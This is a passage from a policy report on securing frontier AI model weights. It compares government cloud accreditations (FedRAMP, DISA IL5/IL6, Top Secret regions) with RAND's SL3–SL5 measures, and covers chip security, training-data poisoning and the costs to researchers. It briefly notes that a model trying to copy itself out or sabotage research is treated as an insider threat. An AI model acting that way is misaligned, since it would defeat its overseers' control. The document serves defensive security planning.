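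FedRAMP changed the schedule in a notice published on November 16. According to Lazarus Alliance, the Class D pilot has moved from December to January 2027, Phase 4 will last until at least June 2027, and the dates in RFC-0033 no longer apply. FedRAMP expects to announce new dates by mid-December. Applicants for the pilot would have needed a full Class C certification before December 1, and only one company held that certification in early November, which may help explain the delay.

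The self-hosted work seems to have slipped too. FedRAMP had planned to publish its opening questions on November 4, but its changelog lists no such document through November 16. FedRAMP originally planned to propose rules on February 10, 2027 and finish the meetings in late March.

Neoclouds may therefore face a gap after Rev5 closes and before 20x opens to them. FedRAMP may not have intended this gap, since its May 2026 phase plan described ending new Rev5 certifications only for "cloud-native" services, while its current guidance sets June 11, 2027 as the end date for all new Rev5 certifications. A neocloud could reasonably ask FedRAMP to keep Rev5 open for self-hosted services until the new rules take effect.

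### A timetable from December 2026

The table follows a neocloud that starts now, has no sponsor and wants 20x Class D. FedRAMP hasn't set most of these dates, so the estimates assume it will repeat its 2026 schedule, in which it published the rules on June 24 and opened Class C on August 31. They also assume the neocloud is as fast as Perplexity, which got Class C about two months after applications opened.

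| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Hire a compliance team, choose an assessor and read FedRAMP's new dates | FedRAMP promised the dates by mid-December |
| Early 2027 | Comment on the draft self-hosted rules | Original date was February 10 |
| June 11, 2027 | Rev5 closes to new applications | Fixed |
| Late June 2027 | FedRAMP publishes the 2027 rules | Same month as in 2026 |
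| End of August 2027 | Class C opens to self-hosted services | Same gap as in 2026 |
| End of October 2027 | Neocloud gets Class C | As fast as Perplexity |
| End of April 2028 | Neocloud becomes eligible for Class D | Proposed six months at Class C |
| End of July 2028 | Neocloud gets Class D | Three months, the length FedRAMP first planned for the pilot |

The total is about 20 months, and nearly every estimate in it is optimistic. If the rules come out six months late, Class D slips to January 2029. FedRAMP also proposes requiring six months at Class C without corrective action, so a serious lapse in the fifth month could restart the six months. RFC-0036 includes some exemptions from the waiting period, but only companies in the pilot, which a neocloud can't join, get a full waiver.

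Before the rules exist, the neocloud can separate its management network, record the firmware on every server and automate its configuration checks. A lab that rents from it benefits from this work in 2027, whatever FedRAMP does.

### A Defense Department authorization at IL5 or IL6

A neocloud with a military customer doesn't have to wait for FedRAMP. DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024) describes two routes to a provisional authorization. A provider can build on an agency's FedRAMP authorization, or it can have an independent assessor test the service against DISA's requirements and DISA validate the results. The second route should remain available after Rev5 ends, but DISA revised its cloud rules in June 2026, so a neocloud should confirm that route still applies.

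The steps are the same for both levels:

1. A Defense Department customer asks DISA to consider the service and supplies at least two analysts for the review.
2. DISA checks the security plan, the test plan and a description of the architecture.
3. The assessor tests the service.
4. A team from DISA and the sponsor goes through the evidence while the provider fixes problems and has them tested again.
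5. DISA writes a recommendation, a department security group comments on it, and DISA's authorizing official decides.
6. The customer accepts the risk of its own use and applies to connect.

Sponsorship is a burden for a military office that wants GPUs because the office has to give up two analysts for months. DISA warns that inexperienced analysts will prolong the review. According to ExecutiveGov, DISA once said that its assessment usually takes three months, but that estimate is old and leaves out the time needed to find a sponsor, prepare documents and build the environment.

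Building an IL5 environment is the larger job. The provider must pay for a connection between its site and one of DISA's access points, which in 2024 were in Equinix data centers in Virginia, California, Texas and Illinois. DISA also checks how the management network connects to the provider's corporate network and whether customers need the internet to reach the controls. A lab would want to know the same things about its own cluster.

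IL5 also requires physical separation between military data and the data of non-federal customers, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What Are the DoD Cloud Computing Security Assessment Requirements?*. A private lab is a non-federal customer, so its training run would have to use hardware separate from the military's. The neocloud could build the lab an identical hall next door, but DISA's authorization wouldn't cover that hall.

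For IL6, the neocloud also needs a facility clearance, cleared staff and a building approved for classified work. AWS estimates that the classified frameworks often delay new technology by 18 to 24 months, and says its consulting partners, which it is promoting, have cut the preparation from more than a year to a few months. Its estimate is for companies that put software into Amazon's regions, where Amazon has already dealt with the buildings and servers. A neocloud that builds its own region must also do that work.

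Both authorizations expire, and DISA can revoke them earlier. To keep them, the provider must fix flaws within 30, 90 or 180 days and pass an annual assessment.

### An intelligence agency's authorization

DISA's process only covers work up to Secret. For Top Secret work, a neocloud needs an intelligence agency to sign a contract, sponsor the clearances and accredit a SCIF. The agency then decides how sensitive the data is and chooses the controls. The neocloud builds the system, government assessors test it, and the agency's authorizing official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. ICD 503 leaves much of the detail to the agency, so a neocloud can't plan the whole process from public documents.

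A neocloud needs a sponsor before it can apply for a facility clearance, and it needs the clearance before its staff can see classified requirements. Some steps can overlap, such as building the SCIF while investigators check the staff. The SCIF alone can take 12 to 24 months, so two years from contract to operation would be a good result for a new entrant.

Amazon opened its first Top Secret region only a year after it signed its CIA contract, but the CIA could itself accredit the site. A neocloud that builds first and looks for an agency afterward would probably wait much longer.

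### Working inside a contractor's accredited site

A neocloud can avoid some of these steps by partnering with a contractor that has already completed them, as CoreWeave plans to do with Leidos. The contractor brings the facility clearance, the government customer and perhaps the building. The neocloud installs its servers and software, and an authorizing official still has to approve the system. Neocloud employees who handle classified data or work unescorted in the SCIF need clearances too.

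This is probably the fastest way for a neocloud to get its technology into classified use, if the contractor has a suitable building. But few existing SCIFs are likely to have the power and cooling for even a tenth of a 100-megawatt hall.

The neocloud may also end up without its own accreditation. Under DISA's rules, if a prime contractor's cloud service relies on a second company's service that has no authorization, assessors examine both together, but the second company doesn't get an authorization that it can use elsewhere. A neocloud should therefore negotiate for copies of the test results on its own equipment, which it could use in a later application. A lab could also learn something from the unclassified parts of those results.

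### Why the routes don't cover a lab's weights

All six routes apply to information the government owns or controls. An agency sponsors a cloud because it wants to put its data there, and the authorizing official accepts the risk to that data. A lab's weights are private property and normally unclassified, so officials have no reason, and in most cases no authority, to accredit a building for them.

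The lab can't solve this by asking the government to classify the weights. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. Older laws cover some private information, such as nuclear weapons data, but none was written for ordinary commercial models. Many labs wouldn't want classification anyway, because they couldn't sell the public access to a Secret model.

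A lab could try to qualify by taking a classified contract. If it trained a model on classified data for the Pentagon, both the data and the resulting weights would belong in an accredited site. But its main commercial model would still be a private project, so the lab would need the agency's permission to train that model on government capacity, and every checkpoint it wanted to take out would have to pass a review designed for state secrets.

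### Amazon's Secret cloud for contractors

AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, Amazon's cloud for defense contractors, is the nearest precedent because private companies use it to run their own work. *AWS Built a Classified Cloud for Select Contractors* (Planche, 2026) summarizes Defense One's report on its launch around the start of July 2026. Northrop Grumman is the first company known to be moving classified programs onto it.

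Contractors used to keep such work on separate networks in their own secure buildings, and sharing data with another company required a new accreditation for each connection. Drew Barnes, a Northrop vice president, said the new cloud "fundamentally changes how we develop and scale sensitive programs at speed". Neither company gave a cost or a measured improvement. Planche points out that Northrop already made heavy use of Amazon's government cloud, so it may have moved first for commercial reasons.

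AWS's Dave Levy said DISA and DCSA helped with the arrangement over several years. Planche found no published standard behind it and no public explanation of how Amazon keeps one contractor's secrets from a competitor on the same infrastructure. An AI lab would want that explanation too, because its rivals rent from the same few hosts.

Northrop can use the region because it has classified contracts. Its agency customers have decided what is secret and require Northrop to protect it, and DCSA has already cleared the company and its staff. When Northrop moves a program to Amazon, the government is approving a new place to keep its own secrets. Northrop's designs may also be valuable to Northrop, but the government didn't admit them for their commercial value.

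The launch shows that the government will accredit a shared commercial cloud for private companies, and that DISA and DCSA can agree on how to supervise it. Both precedents would be useful if Congress or the White House decided that some private model weights should get the same treatment. That would still require a legal basis, and companies without classified contracts would need a sponsor.

### RAND's proposals for AI developers

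*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines how the government or industry could create such a basis. The study draws on expert interviews and seven security regimes in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to develop three models for enforcing security rules on AI developers. It compares these with a fourth approach that relies on voluntary cooperation.

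| Approach | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | How well it limits the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and the order isn't surprising.

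Under government-enforced standards, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department to regulate developers of high-risk models. They would register their models, submit security plans and accept inspections and government penetration tests. The institute could fine them or suspend their operations. Mitch and colleagues give this approach explicit goals for stopping state attackers, which the government's existing labels lack.

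The main objections to it are cost and delay. Mitch and colleagues expect a steep burden on industry. The institute would also have to hire people who understand both GPU clusters and foreign intelligence services, and it would compete with the labs and the NSA for them. It would hold the security plans of every leading lab in one place, which would make it an attractive target.

One route would extend FedRAMP's authorization for federal use to cover AI. Developers that want to sell to federal agencies would choose a Low, Medium or High tier, and an outside assessor would audit them. This is probably the quickest of the three routes, because the White House budget office could set it up through policy guidance, without a new law. Assessors also already know the general method.

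But a developer could avoid the rules by giving up federal customers. Mitch and colleagues expect this to limit how strict the rules can be, because demanding ones would drive companies away. They also base the tiers on the sensitivity of data and the impact of a breach, so a High rating could leave a lab with the same uncertainty about attackers as FedRAMP High does now. The extension would help protect weights only if FedRAMP changed its boundary rule to include the systems that train and store them.

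Under industry-led certification, a consortium of companies and other interested groups would write the standards, and outside assessors would audit members. Companies that failed an audit could publicly lose their certificates. Mitch and colleagues think that developers may take rules more seriously if they helped write them, and that the rules would fit how labs work. But members could set an easy standard, since they need each other's votes and nobody has to join. Large customers, insurers or lenders could make the certificate matter by demanding it, but they would first have to care about state attackers.

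Under self-regulation, the government would help without imposing rules, for example by sharing intelligence, testing labs' defenses and vetting their staff. Companies with the weakest security would not have to improve it. This is the only approach that has visibly started, since the presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers willing companies help with vetting.

FedRAMP has prioritized AI services since August 2025 to get AI tools to agencies sooner, and it added ChatGPT to its priority list in September. There is no public sign that FedRAMP plans to extend the program to cover how developers protect their weights.

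All three compliance models regulate developers, which leaves the neocloud's position unclear. If the lab is responsible for its whole training environment, it will have to pass the rules on to its host by contract. A better design would apply requirements to every company in the stack, as DISA does, and let a host get its data hall certified once for several labs. Otherwise, a neocloud with five lab customers could have the same hall audited five times.

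### The AI Action Plan's data center standards

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to work with industry on new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. These data centers are meant to resist the most capable state attackers, so the plan, like RAND's scale, defines security by the attacker a facility must withstand.

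The recommendation is less helpful for private weights because it concerns data centers for military and intelligence use, and is mainly about running models on the government's most sensitive data. A neocloud could still build to the resulting standard and have an outside firm check the work, as companies do with other NIST documents.

More than a year later, there is no public sign of a finished standard. NIST's July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson is the closest public document, but it is too general for an assessor to test against. The agencies may have written a classified standard, which would help contractors such as Leidos but do little for a lab without clearances. A host that starts construction in early 2027 will have to choose its own specification, most likely by combining the SCIF rules with the draft SL5 standard.

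### Dependence on government goodwill

Any route with a sponsor depends on an agency continuing to want the relationship, and that can change quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company with models available in classified settings. It then sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

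The courts have split over the designation. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

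The majority's reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic, because every lab can influence its models by updating them, and every neocloud can influence a customer's cluster through the management network. Officials normally assess this ability as a technical matter, but after a political dispute it could become grounds for excluding a company. Good security wouldn't necessarily protect that company, because the Anthropic dispute began over how the military could use the models.

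A provider can apply for FedRAMP 20x without an agency sponsor, which offers some protection. Anthropic has a product in that process, as Will reported in November, despite its dispute with the Pentagon. But agencies still decide whether to use a certified service, and classified work has no equivalent process.

A neocloud that accepts a military sponsor may also have to consider the sponsor's view of its other customers. If it hosts a lab that has a dispute with the Pentagon, the neocloud could face pressure to choose between them, even if the law doesn't require it to. A lab should therefore ask for a contract that keeps its cluster running and gives the lab time to move its weights if the host's relationship with the government changes.

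## How far government accreditation reaches toward SL3, SL4 and SL5

A lab that rented an accredited site, or built a copy of one, would still need to know which attackers the site could stop. RAND's 2024 study lists the measures each security level requires, so a lab can compare them with the government's rules one by one.

### Matching RAND's measures to the accreditations

For SL3, RAND calls for a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud. For SL4 it calls for the controls that FedRAMP High requires, and for SL5, protection equivalent to that given to Top Secret compartmented information. It adds that a lab doesn't necessarily need FedRAMP certification for SL4 or government accreditation for SL5.

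FedRAMP High compliance is only one of 41 measures that SL4 adds to the SL3 list, so it does not by itself make a site SL4, though a host could easily claim that it does. FedRAMP High has also become less uniform since RAND published its list, because providers now set most of the values that its controls leave blank.

In the table, "yes" means an accreditation requires the measure or something close to it, "partly" means it requires a weaker version, and "no" means the public rules don't require it. Asterisks mark matches that come from RAND or the draft SL5 standard. The other entries are the author's reading of the public rules, because no agency has published a mapping. Classified rules may require more of a Top Secret region than the last column shows.

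| Level | RAND's measure | FedRAMP High | IL6 | Top Secret region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Cloud network dedicated to sensitive data | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| SL3 | Interfaces that keep authorized users from copying the weights | No | Partly | Partly |
| SL3 | Insider-threat program with repeated screening | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| SL3 | Simulated attacks by an elite outside team with the design, the code and an employee's login | Partly | Partly | Partly |
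| SL4 | FedRAMP High's controls | Yes* | Yes* | Probably |
| SL4 | Separate room and basic protection against emissions | No | Partly | Yes |
| SL4 | Hardware limit on all data leaving | No | No | No |
| SL4 | Confidential computing that withstands physical attack | No | No | No |
| SL4 | Source-code audit of all hardware, including GPUs | No | No | No |
| SL4 | Four independent layers of security | No | No | No |
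| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information | No | Partly | Yes* |
| SL5 | Isolated network that releases at most 50 gigabytes a month | No | Partly | Partly |
| SL5 | Formal verification of key hardware | No | No | No |

The classified regions do well on buildings, staff and separation from other networks, but badly on the chips and on anything that depends on the size of a weights file. myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5* is an unofficial list of the NIST controls that apply at each Impact Level, including IL6.

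The row on independent layers applies RAND's test, under which each layer should still protect the weights if every other layer has failed, and testers attack each one separately. RAND asks for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A classified site's fences, walls, guards, clearances and air gap don't automatically count. An air gap, for example, would fail if it relied on trustworthy staff to keep drives out of the building. Government assessors don't normally test a site this way, at least under the public rules.

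### Copying by authorized users

Someone who is cleared to read a classified report can often save a copy elsewhere on the same network. RAND wouldn't give researchers that freedom with weights even at SL3. It suggests several ways to let them work without it:

- Researchers use only functions that the security team has approved. For fine-tuning, one function could run data forward through the model and another could send corrections back, and neither would return the weights.
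- Researchers run any code they like on a server that releases very little data.
- Researchers work freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out a storage device.

A classified region resembles the last option, so it gets a "partly". But RAND would limit such a network to 50 users, and a government region serves far more. Military work at IL6 often connects to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret data. According to InfusionPoints (2024), that traffic must pass through a boundary access point. Defenders can monitor the connection there, but a great many people use SIPRNet.

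RAND's example figures for the second option are somewhat inconsistent. RAND suggests holding total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year, but also suggests letting up to 50 researcher accounts export 1 gigabyte a month each. Together, 50 accounts could export 600 gigabytes a year, which is 30 percent of a 2-terabyte model and more than a whole copy compressed to 0.5 terabytes. A researcher with one account would need nearly 42 years to take the compressed copy. The per-account quota is therefore a good defense against theft through one account, but a lab also needs the overall limit in case an attacker takes over many accounts.

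At SL4, the limit on outgoing data applies to every connection out of the protected systems, and hardware has to enforce it. RAND gives 5 percent of the weights per year as an example limit. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. That rate would carry roughly 800 tokens of text per second, enough for 16 AI agents each writing 50 tokens per second.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about limits on how much data can leave a site. Some thought the limits would prevent theft without much harm to legitimate use, and others thought they would hinder legitimate use without preventing theft. Whether such limits are practical probably depends on what the site does. A cluster that only trains a model has little to export besides logs and test results, while one that also runs thousands of research agents would exceed the limit immediately.

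### Chips, firmware and suppliers

RAND calls for confidential computing at SL4 to protect the unencrypted weights on a working chip. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. RAND would require the protected part of the chip to withstand physical attack, create its own encryption key, and run only audited and signed code. That code could output the model's answers but never the weights or the key.

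Thiergart and colleagues extend this idea to training. The chip receives encrypted data, blocks the server's access to the relevant memory, then decrypts the data and does the computation. It encrypts the result before restoring the server's access. Data also stays encrypted on the links between chips, which verify one another's identity without relying on the servers. If all of this works, an intruder who controls a server sees only encrypted data.

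The intruder may still be able to give the chip orders, though. Suppose the approved code includes a function that reads one weight. A single use is harmless, but RAND points out that someone could run it again and again until they had the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it. They see promise in two defenses:

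- In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the chip's firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence.
- A lab could allow only large blocks of code, called fused kernels, after verifying that they can't leak data alone or in combination. It wouldn't need the chipmaker's help, but it would have to repeat the verification whenever researchers changed a block.

The firmware that enforces these rules needs checking too. RAND calls for a source-code audit of all hardware at SL4 and describes network cards and GPUs as "a particularly large gap". Government rules require providers to review suppliers and look for counterfeit parts. Those checks can catch a counterfeit GPU, but a genuine one may contain a flaw that nobody outside the manufacturer has looked for.

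The Open Compute Project, through which companies share data center designs, started a program of independent hardware and firmware audits in 2023, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. The reviewers publish reports, and in January 2026 the project added security requirements for specific kinds of device. A lab should ask which of a host's GPUs, network cards and management controllers have a report, because it would learn more about firmware from the answer than from a FedRAMP certificate.

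The missing chip features will take years to arrive because manufacturers have to include them before they finalize a design. Thiergart and colleagues tell labs to approach chipmakers while the next products are still being designed. Government help might be useful for some smaller components. The Trusted Foundry program, for example, supplies chips from vetted manufacturers, but a private company can use it only if it has a government contract.

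### Screening training data

RAND's lists concentrate on theft and say very little about poisoned training data, and a classified region's checks for malware wouldn't catch it.

Thiergart and colleagues want a lab to screen everything a model might take in, including text, code, images, audio and configuration files. Automated detectors check the data in the staging area, and people review what the detectors flag. The lab also records which version of a detector checked each file, so it can rescan the file when detectors improve.

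Human review is of limited use at this scale. If a lab collects 10 trillion tokens and the detectors flag 0.01 percent, reviewers would have a billion tokens to read, which would take one person about 25 years of full-time work at 250 words a minute. The draft standard therefore lets a lab review a sample. A lab would probably discard most of the flagged text, but the poison that the detectors miss is a harder problem, and no accreditation or draft standard addresses it well.

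### How the draft SL5 standard builds on IL6

Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 standard on IL6. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an undated online tool, describes IL6 as a stack of four documents. FedRAMP High is at the bottom, then CNSSI 1253, then an overlay for classified information, then the Defense Department's own additions. Where two of them conflict, the one later in the stack applies. SL5 starts from this stack, changes some of the selections and adds new controls. Labs can also choose extra controls if they distrust their construction firms or regard their own AI as a possible insider threat. Two more sets of extra controls are still placeholders.

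The June 4, 2026 update by Thiergart and colleagues contains 43 controls in 10 families. It is still version 0.1, and the task force's website may have a later one. Nearly all of the controls already exist in the NIST catalog, and the draft adds guidance to them or fills in details they leave blank. For example, one NIST control requires an organization to prevent data from leaking out and to test whether it still can. Thiergart and colleagues add that the organization should prevent leaks with a hardware cap. IL6 already requires some of the underlying controls, such as personnel screening, so 43 is not the number of controls separating IL6 from SL5.

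The draft also covers only measures that take years to prepare. SL5 will need many others, including most of those in existing high-security standards. Thiergart and colleagues have promised a detailed mapping from IL6 to SL5 in a future version, and until they publish it, nobody can say exactly how far an IL6 region falls short of SL5.

No existing classified region is publicly known to have these additions:

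- a hardware cap on outbound data that makes copying the weights impractically slow
- GPUs that control access to their own memory, whatever the server does
- tamper protection for GPUs' computing cores and memory
- signatures on all code that runs on a GPU, along with a defense against composition attacks
- screening of training data for poison

The cap would be the easiest to install, though agencies have little use for one. The GPU features are the hardest, since a region that buys commercial chips can't add them afterward. Amazon designs its own Trainium chips and could include the features in a future version, but it hasn't publicly said that its classified regions will have them.

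Thiergart and colleagues also treat a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as an insider threat, although this version of their work has no measures specifically for it. Government insider-threat rules are about people, so an accredited region may have no plan for a misbehaving model even if it keeps excellent records on every technician.

### Testing the argument for accreditation

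A host might argue that a lab's weights would be safe in the host's accredited region. That argument assumes that state attackers can't break into accredited regions, that the controls work for training, and that the accreditation covers everywhere the weights go.

#### Do accredited regions resist state attackers?

The best evidence for these regions' security is that the government trusts them with its own secrets and can test them in ways a private company can't. Schellman notes that the Defense Department's revised cloud guide includes a right to conduct penetration tests at IL6. Government testers may know attack methods that no commercial firm has seen. If an intelligence agency discovers a new method, officials can tighten the requirements without explaining why. Government contractors can also use network encryptors that the NSA has certified to a higher level than the commercial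 ones in the draft SL5 standard. There is no public report of foreign hackers stealing data in bulk from Amazon's classified regions.

A right to test doesn't mean that anyone has tested a particular region, and the department would be unlikely to publish any results. The government would probably also keep a serious breach classified, so a lab can't infer much from the lack of reported breaches.

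Foreign states have also broken into older classified networks. In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz spread through US military systems, including classified ones, after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop in the Middle East. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. *Jumping the Air Gap*, a 2021 study by the security company ESET that RAND also cites, covers 15 years of efforts by states to breach air-gapped networks. Amazon's regions are newer and probably much better defended than the military's networks were in 2008, but those networks also had official approval.

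Secret threat intelligence is valuable and hard for a private lab to replace. But it helps the lab only if officials use it to set a requirement that protects weights, or share it with someone at the lab who has a clearance. A lab with no cleared staff has to trust that officials have used the intelligence to set such a requirement.

On balance, a Top Secret region could probably stop many OC4 operations. The public evidence doesn't support the same claim about OC5.

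#### Do the controls suit training?

Much of the NIST catalog applies to any large computer system. The Foundation for American Innovation calls many of the catalog's control families "foundational", and Thiergart and colleagues chose it as their base because high-security organizations already use it. Without it, a lab would have to write its own rules for logins, visitors, repairs and backups, and would probably omit some.

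The catalog is less helpful where training differs from other computing work. Standard tools can't inspect most of the traffic between GPUs. The foundation also found that existing standards don't define weights and checkpoints as critical data. It says labs and operators therefore either treat a training site like any other data center or improvise controls. Accreditation can show that a host has implemented ordinary security controls well, but a lab still has to add nearly all the controls for the GPUs and training data.

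#### Does the accreditation cover everywhere the weights go?

A thief needs to reach only one copy of a model, so the model needs protection in all five settings that RAND lists: training, research, internal use, service to the public and installation at a customer's site.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab keeps one copy of its model weights in each of five settings, and each copy has a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is 23 percent. If the lab then moves training to an accredited region and cuts the risk there to 1 percent, the total falls only to 19 percent, because the other four copies are no safer than before.

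Keeping every copy of the weights in accredited sites can work for a military model, whose users are all on classified networks. But a commercial lab has to serve customers over the internet, and there is currently no route for getting its private weights accredited. Even inside the assessment boundary, approval doesn't prove that anyone has traced the data's path, since FedRAMP approved GCC High without a full account of it. This is the weakest of the three premises, and a lab can't fix it by choosing a higher accreditation.

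### What the controls cost researchers

Starting at SL3, RAND's measures interfere with research. Many popular tools for debugging a model or studying its internals read the weights directly, so researchers would have to change those tools or give them up. At SL4, any change to the software that controls access to the weights has to wait at least 24 hours, which gives colleagues time to notice a malicious one. Popular machine learning software would probably fail SL4's security review because it relies on too many outside packages. At SL5, staff can't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

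The draft SL5 standard's testing and signing rule for weight enclaves goes further, though its direct cost may be bearable. Suppose a 90-day run on 50,000 GPUs needs 30 urgent fixes, and the cluster sits idle for four hours while each one is tested and signed. At $2 per GPU-hour, the delays would add five days and $12 million to a run that would otherwise cost $216 million, an increase of about 6 percent.

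The larger loss is probably the experiments that researchers never try because approval takes too long, though no good public estimate of this loss exists. The draft's looser rules for the outer network should help researchers who can work with smaller models, but should do much less for those who study the main model.

The number of people who could work with the weights would also fall. RAND's SL3 limits are 100 people for output-limited access, 50 for the isolated network and 20 for the ability to make copies. Some of its experts wanted the total in the low tens, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or impossible. A classified region would add citizenship rules, which could exclude much of a lab's research staff. RAND's lists contain no citizenship requirement, so a lab that copies the controls without seeking accreditation can avoid excluding them.

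A neocloud would also need more security staff. RAND asks for at least two dozen people at SL3, or 5 percent of the organization if that is larger. It asks for about 100 at SL4, including at least ten with first-hand experience of state hacking groups. Few neoclouds could easily hire that team, and they would compete with the labs for the same people.

Protecting research ideas would be even harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss measures that affect remote work, travel and communication, and warn that some may need government support and years of preparation.

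The SL5 task force proposes building the site early and applying the strictest rules later. The lab would then pay for the building and chips in advance but delay most of the harm to research. Choosing when to apply those rules is difficult. On the default path, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A lab's leaders would have to slow research just as it was progressing fastest, perhaps while competitors carried on as before.

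### Standards that start from the weights

Several groups are trying to avoid these mismatches by starting from the model instead of government data.

| Approach | Attacker it is meant to stop | Covers training | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government accreditation | Not specified | Only if the assessment boundary includes the cluster | A government official, often using an outside assessor |
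| RAND's SL3 standard | OC3, if it follows the 2024 definition | Probably | Not public |
| Draft SL5 standard | OC5 | Yes | For the building, the company's own security staff |
| RAND's secure inference data centers | The most capable states | No | No public scheme |

RAND has been turning its SL3 benchmark into a standard. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on AI data center security lists a presentation of it by Jair Aguirre of RAND. The text of the standard does not appear to be public. SL3 is a sensible level to standardize first because RAND's experts disagreed only about its details. It also requires no SCIF or government clearances, so a well-run neocloud could realistically meet it.

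An SL3 standard would postpone protection against state attackers, a serious limitation for the labs that most need protection. It would also need someone to verify and enforce compliance, because otherwise a host could award itself SL3. Mitch and colleagues at RAND count compliance verification and enforcement among the four foundations of a working security regime.

RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centers is far more ambitious. RAND proposes SL5 buildings that only run finished models. Designers would divide the system into strictly separated parts, connect them with one-way data diodes, and use mathematical proofs to check the rules for moving information between them. They would include only the features needed for that task, down to the circuits. RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

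The design works because a finished model simply takes in a request and returns an answer, and its software can stay the same for months. Engineers can therefore write down exactly what should cross each boundary and prove that nothing else does.

During training, thousands of GPUs exchange updates, so one-way links between them would stop the run. The cluster also has to write checkpoints that contain all the weights. Changes to the code may invalidate a proof that took months to complete. When a run goes wrong, researchers need to look inside it, which the design is meant to prevent.

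RAND faced the same difficulty in 2024, when it proposed sealed hardware modules that could run and fine-tune a model but never output its weights. It did not resolve how the modules would keep the weights synchronized during training, or how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the updates. It expected labs to train on a completely isolated network and load the finished weights into the modules there, so that the weights would leave only in sealed hardware. A secure inference center could fit the same plan, but the lab would still need an SL5 training site to supply the weights, and nobody has publicly shown one.

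### What leading labs commit to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists security for model weights as a shared component of 12 companies' policies, but their targets vary. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state programs that specifically target the company. That puts its target a little below SL3. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommended security in line with SL2 for several dangerous capabilities, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

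Companies revise these policies often, so a host or investor should read the current version before relying on either target. The policies also describe what companies intend to do. No public assessment places any leading lab at SL4 or SL5, and the Institute for Security and Technology states that current best practices at frontier labs don't reach SL5.

A lab's security level can also fall without any change to its defenses. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. A criminal group that an SL3 site could stop in 2024 may now have tools that only a state had then. If a host claims SL3, a lab should therefore ask when an outside team last attacked the site and whether that team used current AI models.
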